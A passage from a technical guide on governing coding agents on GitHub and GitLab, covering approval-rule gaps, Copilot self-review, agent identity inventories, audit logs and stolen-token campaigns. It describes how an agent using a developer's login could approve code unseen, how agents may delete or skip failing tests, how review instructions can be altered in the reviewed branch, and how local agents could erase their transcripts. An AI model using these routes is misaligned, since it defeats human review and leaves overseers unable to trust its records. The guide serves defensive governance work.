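An agent that uses Ana's account has the widest access of the five, yet the approval rule works as intended for the agent's own pull requests. GitHub treats them as Ana's, so a colleague such as Ben has to approve them. But the agent can also approve other people's pull requests in her name. If Ben's change is waiting for review, the agent could approve it without her knowledge by running one `gh` command from her terminal.

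Ana can apparently satisfy the rule alone by using a bot account. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* bars two people from approving a pull request: its author and the person who assigned Copilot to the issue behind it. When Ana's own bot opens the pull request, she is neither.

A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests* supports this reading. A customer wanted one automation to approve low-risk changes that another had written, but GitHub blocked the approval because both ran as `cursor[bot]`. The reply suggested connecting the customer's own GitHub account, so that the pull request would be in the customer's name and the bot could approve it. One agent would then write the change and another would approve it, without a person having to read it.

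The reply came from Cursor's forum, not from GitHub, so the firm should check for itself. It can set up a test repository with the same rules, have the bot open a pull request, and have Ana approve it. If GitHub then lets her merge it, that confirms the gap.

Ana's approval of her bot's code still has some value. She didn't write the code and may notice a mistake in it, although she could miss a problem that came from her own instructions. The approval doesn't protect against Ana herself or someone who has taken over her account, because either could tell the bot what to write and then approve the result. If the bot runs in her ordinary terminal, it may be able to do both steps without her, opening the pull request with its own token and approving it with her `gh` login.

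A pull request opened with the workflow token has the same weakness. GitHub's setting "Allow GitHub Actions to create and approve pull requests" covers both actions, so if the firm turns it on to let an agent open pull requests, workflows can also approve them. Ana could then have a workflow approve a pull request she opened herself. GitHub (2022) explained that restricting this setting reduces the risk of a user merging a change that no other person has reviewed.

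In *actions_can_approve_pull_requests*, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, rates letting workflows approve pull requests as a high-severity problem. It describes an attacker who adds a workflow that approves the attacker's own pull request, then merges the change unnoticed. It also says GitHub grants this permission by default, but that may be out of date, so administrators should check the setting.

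The Claude workflow built earlier for "billing" avoids the problem, because Ana opens the pull request herself.

### How GitHub and GitLab treat the person who asked

GitHub has closed the gap for its own agent with a special rule. When Ana asks Copilot for a pull request, Copilot is the author, but her approval doesn't count toward any approvals the repository requires, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent on whether she can submit an approval at all, but any required approval has to come from somebody else. If the repository requires no approvals, the rule has no effect and Ana can merge the change alone.

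The documented restriction on approval applies to the person who asked for the pull request, but other people may also direct the agent. If Ben later comments "@copilot use the other date library", the restriction doesn't cover him, even though he has influenced the code. Similarly, GitHub prevents an automation's creator from approving its pull requests, but if Ana created the automation and Ben's comment started it, Ben can still approve the result.

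Group chats make this more likely, because several people can steer one session. In August 2026, GitHub began letting administrators require an additional approval for Copilot pull requests that come from Microsoft Teams, according to Digital Magazin's *GitHub: Dritte Freigabe für Copilot-PRs aus Teams* (2026).

GitLab reaches the same result for Ana. Her flow's service account creates the commits and opens the merge request, but GitLab names her as the author, so its usual rule against authors approving their own work applies to her.

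GitLab gives compliance as the reason, citing four frameworks that call for separation of duties: SOC 2 and ISO 27001 (information security), the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act (financial reporting) and FedRAMP (US government approval of cloud services). GitLab says these typically forbid a user to both write a change and approve it for production. It argues that, for compliance purposes, asking an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing it, and that the service account acts as a proxy for the user's intent. This is a vendor's reading of the frameworks, so a firm bound by one of them should still ask its auditor.

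GitLab's approach is more general than GitHub's exception, which covers Copilot but not Ana's own bot. GitLab's also covers custom flows and outside companies' agents that run with composite identity. It doesn't help with scheduled flows, which have no human user to name. The person who set up a scheduled flow may therefore be able to approve its merge requests, and a firm that uses scheduled flows should test this.

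GitLab's default settings also let people bypass the rule. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, the creator of a merge request can edit its approval rules and override the ban on approving it, unless the firm has locked them. People who add commits to someone else's merge request can also approve it by default. These settings are available only on the Premium and Ultimate plans.

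GitHub's approach makes it easier to see which pull requests came from an agent, but its features don't all use "author" in the same way. Since June 2026, a search for Ana's pull requests has also returned those Copilot opened on her behalf, according to GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026). Anyone checking past approvals should look at which account opened each pull request, because the search results mix Ana's own with Copilot's.

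### When Copilot approves the change

Until September 2026, Copilot's reviews of pull requests were only advisory. GitHub then released a preview in which Copilot code review, a separate feature from the cloud agent, can submit an approval that counts toward the required number. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, the feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it for the enterprise, the organisation or a single repository. Repository administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval if someone pushes new commits.

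GitHub says Copilot code review can also give the cloud agent's pull requests a full review. If Ana's firm turned approvals on, she could assign the date bug to Copilot and let Copilot approve the fix. A person would still have to mark the draft as ready, merge it and, by default, allow the workflows to run. The documented rules let Ana do all three without reading the code. The firm should check whether Copilot does approve its own agent's work before relying on the feature or ruling it out.

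The best argument for allowing this is that people can't keep up with the code awaiting review. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) reports that in a survey of 200 security and technology leaders by the security vendor ArmorCode, 40% named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their biggest software security challenge. A reviewer with a long queue may approve changes after a glance, whereas Copilot examines each one. Waiting a day for a colleague to approve a spelling correction in the documentation also does little for security.

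Copilot's reviews find real problems. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that GitHub tested them on a benchmark of 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. With a budget of $3 per review, two models from different companies together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model arrangement. In GitHub's live tests, the middle of three review levels took about four minutes and cost $1.18 at the median, and 75% of its comments identified real issues.

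Even the better arrangement missed about a third of the critical bugs. The results don't show whether Copilot is worse than a hurried colleague, because they include no comparison with human reviewers. They also measure how many bugs Copilot finds, but a firm deciding whether to let Copilot approve code needs to know how often it approves a change that contains a serious bug.

There are more specific reasons for caution:

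- Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review, according to GitHub. Whoever wrote the change can therefore alter the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request, which is how the attacks on review judgement described earlier worked.
- Copilot skips some files, including `package.json` and `Gemfile.lock`, which list the outside packages a project uses. Its approval is no evidence that a new dependency is safe.
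- The same model may write the code and review it. GitHub's own tests found that models from different companies notice different bugs, so a reviewer from the same company is more likely to share the writer's blind spots.

GitHub still tells users to add a human review to Copilot's feedback. Its guide to reviewing agents' pull requests, published in May 2026, treats automated review as a filter to run before a person looks, according to @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026). The guide warns that agents sometimes get failing tests to pass by deleting or skipping them. This could easily happen in Ana's task, since editing the date test may be easier than fixing the date code. For a complex change, the guide recommends asking for a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. It also points out that a colleague may know about past incidents and operating limits that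 aren't recorded in the repository.

For "billing", the firm could reasonably let Copilot approve changes in a folder of user documentation. This permission should cover only that folder, not all Markdown files, because those include agents' instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`. Code, tests, dependency lists and workflow files should still need a person's approval.

### Branch rules and how to test them

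Requiring two approvals prevents Ana from being the only person to approve her own bot's work, but only if both approvals must come from people. If Copilot or a workflow can supply one, Ana can supply the other. The requirement also takes up a third person's time whenever a developer opens a pull request themselves.

A simpler solution is to let the bot push its branch but not open pull requests. The developer who asked for the work opens the pull request and so can't approve it. The firm can then use GitHub's required reviewer rule (*Required reviewer rule is now generally available*, February 2026) to require approval from a named team for chosen files. The team should contain no machine users, and the rule must require at least one approval, because a setting of zero only notifies the team.

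GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes most of the other GitHub rules in this table. The firm should run the tests in a repository with the same settings as "billing".

| Gap | Setting that closes it | Test and expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana approves her own bot's pull request | Remove the bot's permission to write pull requests | The bot tries to open one, and GitHub refuses |
| Ben adds code to Ana's pull request, then approves it | Require approval of the most recent reviewable push | Ben pushes a commit and approves; merging stays blocked |
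| New code arrives after an approval | Dismiss stale approvals when someone pushes new commits | Ben approves, Ana pushes a change, and Ben's approval disappears |
| A workflow approves a pull request | Turn off "Allow GitHub Actions to create and approve pull requests" | A workflow with `pull-requests: write` tries to approve one and fails |
| Copilot's approval is the only one | Require a team's approval for code, tests, dependency lists, workflows and agent instructions | Copilot approves a code change; merging stays blocked until a team member approves |
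| An administrator or App skips the rules | Remove them from the bypass list | An administrator tries to merge an unapproved change and can't |
| On GitLab, Ana changes the rules for her own merge request | Prevent editing approval rules in merge requests | Ana starts a flow, then tries to remove the required approval and can't |
| On GitLab, Ben adds commits, then approves them | Prevent approvals by users who add commits | Ben pushes a commit to Ana's merge request and can't approve it |

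The firm should also repeat the Copilot test with Ana as a member of the required team, to confirm that her approval doesn't satisfy the team rule for a pull request she requested.

None of the GitHub rules in the table can distinguish Ben from an agent that uses Ben's login to approve. GitLab can require people to enter their password or sign in again before they approve, which makes approving as Ben harder for an agent that has only a saved token. On GitHub, the firm has to keep agents away from reviewers' logins, using the separation described earlier for local agents.

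## Auditing agent identities and tracing an action to its source

If Ben notices three weeks after a merge that the date test in "billing" sends the staging database's password to an unfamiliar website, he can see which commit added the request. He still needs to find out which agent or person made the commit, who asked for the work and what else that account could reach. Finding out is much easier if the firm already has a list of its agents' identities and has kept the right logs.

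### Building the inventory

GitHub has no single page that lists every way an agent can act, so the firm has to combine several searches.

| How an agent gets access | Where to look | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Apps | The organisation's list of installed Apps | Apps that a developer has authorised to act as her |
| Machine users and service accounts | Members and outside collaborators; on GitLab, each project's member list | Accounts that look like ordinary employees' accounts |
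| Personal access tokens | The organisation's list of fine-grained tokens | Classic tokens |
| Workflow jobs | A search of workflow files for agent actions and commands | Scripts that start an agent indirectly, and files on other branches |
| Cloud roles | The cloud provider's rules on which GitHub jobs may use each role | Permanent cloud keys stored as secrets |
| Local agents | The software list for company laptops, and MCP configuration files | Developers' own computers |

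Personal tokens are the hardest to count. GitHub has a newer "fine-grained" type, which a user limits to chosen repositories, and an older "classic" type with broader scopes. An organisation's owners can list the fine-grained tokens that can access its repositories. They can see classic tokens only if the organisation uses single sign-on, and then only the ones members have authorised for single sign-on. The organisation can also block classic tokens altogether, which is simpler than tracking them.

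For each identity, the firm should record an owner, a purpose, the permissions, the expiry date and the last use. Three entries might look like this:

| Identity | Owner | Purpose | Permissions | Expiry | Last use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-fixing App | Ana | Fix failing tests | Write code and read issues in "billing" | Tokens last an hour; replace the key by 1 March | Yesterday |
| Claude workflow's model key | Ben | Pay for Claude in "billing" | Model calls only | None; replace each quarter | Today |
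| Token of an old release bot | Nobody | Unknown | Write to all 40 repositories | None | Eight months ago |

Entries like the release bot's token make the audit worthwhile. Old credentials often keep working because nobody has a reason to remove them. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*, a Help Net Security article written from GitGuardian's point of view, reports that more than 64% of the secrets GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

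A thief's use of a token also updates its "last use" date, so a recent date isn't always reassuring. If Ana says she stopped using a token in spring and the list shows activity last week, the firm should investigate.

### What each record proves

The author's name on Ben's suspicious commit is almost no evidence of who made it. Safnet's *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* describes how a developer forged a Copilot commit in June 2025. The developer copied the identity from one of the agent's real commits onto a new one and opened a pull request that appeared to contain Copilot's work. The forged commit had no "Verified" badge, but neither did the real ones, because Copilot's agent couldn't sign commits at the time. The developer had to turn off the repository's signing rule to accept the agent's work, and judged the trade-off worthwhile.

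Copilot cloud agent has signed all its commits since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). This lets it work in repositories that require signed commits. Reviewers should be suspicious of any later commit that names Copilot as its author but lacks GitHub's "Verified" badge.

Attackers also forge commit author names. In the Megalodon campaign on 18 May 2026, they pushed 5,718 malicious commits to 5,561 repositories in about six hours, using names such as "build-bot" and "ci-bot", CPO Magazine reports. Someone skimming the history could easily mistake these for routine automation. According to SecurityWeek, one maintainer published a package from the altered code without noticing the changes.

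A signature ties a commit to a key, so its value depends on who can use the key. If Ana has set Git to sign her commits automatically, an agent in her terminal may also sign with her key. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* (2024) explains that a verified commit keeps its Verified badge after someone replaces or removes the key. This is convenient when an employee leaves, but a commit signed with a stolen key also keeps its badge. GitHub stores the time of verification, which Ben can compare with the date of a known theft.

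GitHub's audit log is better evidence of who asked for the work than the co-author line, because GitHub writes the log itself. Entries for agents include the user the agent acted for, according to GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026). Entries for actions from an agent session also have an `agent_session_id`, which lets an administrator find other actions from the same session. Enterprise owners can search the last 180 days of agent activity, according to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*.

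The audit log records events such as a new pull request, but not each step the agent took. The session log records those steps, including the commands the agent ran, the test output it saw and the reasoning it gave. The reasoning is the model's own account, so the commands are better evidence of what the agent did.

GitHub says the link from a Copilot commit to its session log is permanent, but the enterprise-wide list of sessions covers only 28 days, according to GitHub's *Governing agents in GitHub Enterprise*. Ben's session should still be on that list after three weeks. The firm should open the link in a much older commit to check whether the log is still there.

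### Could it, did it run, and what did it read?

GitLab separates three kinds of evidence about a service account: its project membership, the sessions that used it, and the data it requested. This distinction is useful on any code host because people often assume that an account with access to a project has used that access.

In the earlier example, a price list from "contracts" appears in a comment on "billing". If the firm uses GitLab, the investigator first checks whether the flow's service account is a member of "contracts". The project's current member list is the best source, because some membership changes for built-in flows create no audit event. Membership shows only that the flow could have read the price list.

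The session list then shows whether a flow ran at the relevant time and which user GitLab attributes it to. Each session's job log lists the commands that ran on the runner. GitLab deletes sessions after a retention period, so an investigator who starts too late may be unable to link the service account to a particular run.

GitLab's `api_request_access_with_scope` audit event records the method and path of requests that the flow made through the REST API. It doesn't cover requests through the GraphQL API or Git operations such as cloning a repository, so a flow could copy all of "contracts" without creating one of these events. The job log might still show the copy, so the investigator needs both records.

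These events appear only in the log for a whole GitLab installation, not in a group's or project's log. A firm that runs its own installation can also search the API logs for the field `meta.scoped_user`, which identifies the user behind a request made with composite identity. For scheduled flows, an auditor can trace an action only to the service account and whoever set up the schedule. GitLab also stores more detailed AI audit events, but only if someone turned this on before the session ran.

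### Tracing the commit in "billing"

If *Copilot cloud agent* made Ben's suspicious commit on GitHub, the trail is fairly complete:

1. The signature confirms that Copilot made the commit.
2. The link in the commit message opens the session log, where Ben finds the command or edit that added the network request.
3. An administrator looks up the session in the audit log and confirms that it ran on Ana's behalf, without relying on the co-author line.
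4. The session leads back to the issue Ana assigned, which Marek wrote. Ben reads the issue and its edit history.

If the issue contains a sentence asking for the request, the log can show that the agent read the sentence and then made the change. That is strong evidence, but not proof, that the sentence caused the change. Ben also can't tell from GitHub whether Marek wrote the sentence himself, copied it from a customer's email or had lost control of his account. If the agent used an MCP server, Ben also needs the log of the service that the server connects to.

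If the *Claude workflow* made the commit, GitHub records the push under its Actions bot. Other workflows in "billing" that use the workflow token push under the same name, so Ben has to match the push to a workflow run by time and branch. The run shows that Ana's comment started it, and the version of the workflow file it used shows which tools and permissions the agent had.

The job log may not include everything the agent read and did. The firm can save the agent's full transcript, but should limit who can read it because it may contain secrets. Ben can't trace the action all the way to its source if someone has deleted the run. Anyone with write access to the repository can delete a run, as can a job whose token has the `actions: write` permission. Ana's workflow doesn't grant that permission, so the agent can't use its workflow token to delete its own run.

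If an *agent in Ana's terminal* made the commit, the repository's activity page shows only that Ana's account pushed it. On GitHub Enterprise Cloud, the audit log can also identify the token. But as of 2025, GitHub kept pushes and other Git events there for only seven days, so Ben would need a copy the firm had stored elsewhere. Even then, GitHub's records lead only to the account and token Ana shares with her agent, so Ben has to ask her and examine her laptop.

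### Why local agents leave the weakest trail

Agents such as Claude Code and Codex save transcripts of their sessions in the user's home directory. These may answer Ben's question, but any process running as Ana, including the agent and any malware on the laptop, can edit or delete them. Ben therefore can't conclude anything from a missing transcript, and one that shows nothing wrong is only weak evidence that nothing wrong happened.

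The security vendor Adversa AI reports in *GitHub Copilot Agent Security Risks* that local Copilot sessions create no structured record of commands or file changes by default. Since July 2026, some firms have been able to send prompts, responses and tool calls to their own log systems, using a feature described in GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). The feature also covers sessions in Visual Studio Code and JetBrains editors, and an agent on a developer's laptop can't alter the copies after they leave the machine.

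The preview is open only to enterprises that manage their users' GitHub accounts centrally or store their data in a chosen region, according to GitHub. It covers only Copilot. GitHub still tells administrators in its governance guide that they can't export session transcripts, but this is out of date for firms with the preview.

Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, presents a way to keep better records for Claude Code and Codex. It uses a *hook*, a program that the agent's software calls before the agent runs a command or edits a file. For Ana's agent, it works like this:

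1. The hook converts the agent's request into a standard form and checks it against a policy file.
2. It calculates a *hash* of both the request and the policy. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change.
3. It writes the decision and both hashes to a log on disk.
4. Only after the log is safely on disk does it allow the action.

Each log entry also includes the hash of the entry before it:

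hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(entry *n*, including the hash of entry *n* − 1)

If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry. The firm can later issue a signed receipt for any decision, and an auditor can check the receipt against an exported part of the log without access to the laptop.

Zhou tested the hook with the real Claude Code and Codex programs, but a script supplied the actions instead of a model. In all eight cases, the programs applied the hook's decision to allow or block a command or file edit. The check added about 85 milliseconds to a typical call, which Ana would hardly notice.

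Zhou's tests also show how a signed record can mislead. The original verifier accepted five receipts with valid signatures that contradicted the log, for example by stating a different decision. It rejected them once Zhou added the missing comparisons. In another test, the software for Codex joined each command's arguments with spaces before calculating the hash. As a result, two commands with different arguments looked identical in the log, and no later check can recover the difference.

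Someone can delete the chain's newest entries without being detected, because the shorter log is still consistent. Storing a checkpoint elsewhere makes the deletion detectable, but only if the log is cut to before the checkpoint. In a test with 600 entries and a checkpoint at entry 400, Zhou could detect a log cut to 350 entries but not one cut to 550.

The design also depends on the laptop, the hook and the signing key being trustworthy. If Ana's agent runs under her own system account, it may be able to reach all three. The separate system account or container recommended earlier for local agents would help, as long as the key and log stay outside it. Even then, a receipt shows only that the hook allowed a request, not whether the command ran or what it did.

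### When the account's owner did nothing

Sometimes an audit trail leads to a person who had no part in the action. From 10 November 2026, attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to plant a secret-stealing script in repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos*. The security company Aikido named the campaign wfx-loot. Nothing in the reports suggests that coding agents carried it out, but the script collected tokens for AI tools, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot, along with other secrets.

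The larger figures in the news mostly count harmless pull requests that the attackers opened to test their access. Aikido found that 4,837 compromised accounts had opened them in 61,764 repositories. The script itself reached far fewer repositories. SafeDep, another security company, checked only the main branches of public projects and found malicious commits in 8,093 repositories, according to *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026). Aikido later confirmed about 1,970 cases in which the script ran and sent out credentials, according to Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*.

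A stolen token endangers every repository its owner can write to, including other people's. In wfx-loot, 10,431 of the test pull requests went to repositories that the compromised account didn't own. If a thief took Ana's `gh` login, the firm would have to check its own repositories and warn any outside projects she can change. Revoking her personal access token might not be enough. StepSecurity found that some of the stolen tokens came from the GitHub App of the hosting company Fly.io and let the attacker act as the users who had connected their accounts. The firm can see which connections to remove if its inventory includes authorised Apps.

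The malicious commits in 28 repositories of the WebdriverIO project carried the name of the project's own bot, according to iXBT's *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026). A familiar bot name therefore isn't evidence that the bot's usual software made the commit.

The attackers also removed much of the evidence. They often reverted their change within a minute, then deleted the workflow run and its logs, sometimes leaving only a skipped number in the run history. The script could forge passing status checks, the test results that a branch rule may require before a merge, so a green tick on a commit doesn't prove that the tests ran.

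Records elsewhere may survive when an attacker deletes a workflow run. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that in October 2026, a campaign called Gheist planted workflows in private repositories and deleted the runs seconds later. GitHub's audit log still showed the runs and their deletion. Amazon's cloud log, CloudTrail, showed the victims' workflows taking on cloud roles from the attacker's branches. GitHub's hold on suspicious runs covers only public repositories, so it didn't help these victims and wouldn't protect "billing" either.

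Replacing the stolen secrets does not remove any access that the attackers created with them. The wfx-loot script could change an AWS role to accept requests from any AWS account. In Azure, it could add *federated credentials*, which let workflows in the compromised repository sign in without a stored secret. The firm also has to find and undo these changes in each cloud account.

A response to a stolen token should therefore include these steps:

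1. Revoke the token and any App authorisations that the thief may have used.
2. List every repository the token could write to, and check the audit log for pushes and deleted runs.
3. Replace every secret that workflows in those repositories could read.
4. Look in the cloud accounts for new keys, accounts, roles and trust rules, and remove those that nobody can explain.
5. Test that the old credentials no longer work.

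A firm would normally check which applications depend on a credential before replacing it, to avoid an outage, but it can't spend long on this once a thief has the credential. In a case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub, found a secret and began taking data from a cloud vault within five minutes, according to Help Net Security. A good inventory lets the firm look up the dependencies quickly.

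In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attackers put their script into workflow files left by GhostAction, a campaign from the previous month that Aikido thinks was probably run by someone else. Some of GhostAction's victims apparently hadn't finished cleaning up.

### A quarterly check

Ana's firm could run this check every three months. Someone who didn't set up the agents should do it, and should ask for the evidence in the middle column instead of accepting a "yes".

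| Check | Evidence required | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent identity has an owner | The inventory, compared with current lists of Apps, accounts, tokens and workflows | An identity is missing, or its owner has left |
| Credentials expire and are still in use | Expiry and last-use dates | A token has no end date, or nobody has used it all quarter |
| Permissions match the purpose | Each identity's permissions and repository list | The list says "All repositories", or nobody can explain a permission |
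| Agents use the intended account | The host's record of a test push from each type of agent | A bot's push appears under a developer's account |
| Someone can trace an agent's commit | One real commit per identity model, followed back to the request | A step relies only on the author or co-author line |
| Logs last long enough | A known event from last quarter, found in the firm's own log store | The only copy was on the host or laptop and is gone |
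| Nobody has hidden a workflow run | Audit entries for deleted runs, and any gaps in run numbers | Nobody can explain a deletion |
| Cloud access hasn't changed unexpectedly | Roles, trust rules and federated credentials, compared with last quarter's copy | A role accepts any account, or nobody requested a new entry |
| Revocation works | A failed login with a credential the firm removed this quarter | The old credential still works |
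| A second person approved agents' code | A sample of merged pull requests, with the requester and approver of each | The same person did both |

If nobody can explain an identity, the firm should suspend it before deleting it. A suspended App is easy to restore if the release process turns out to depend on it.
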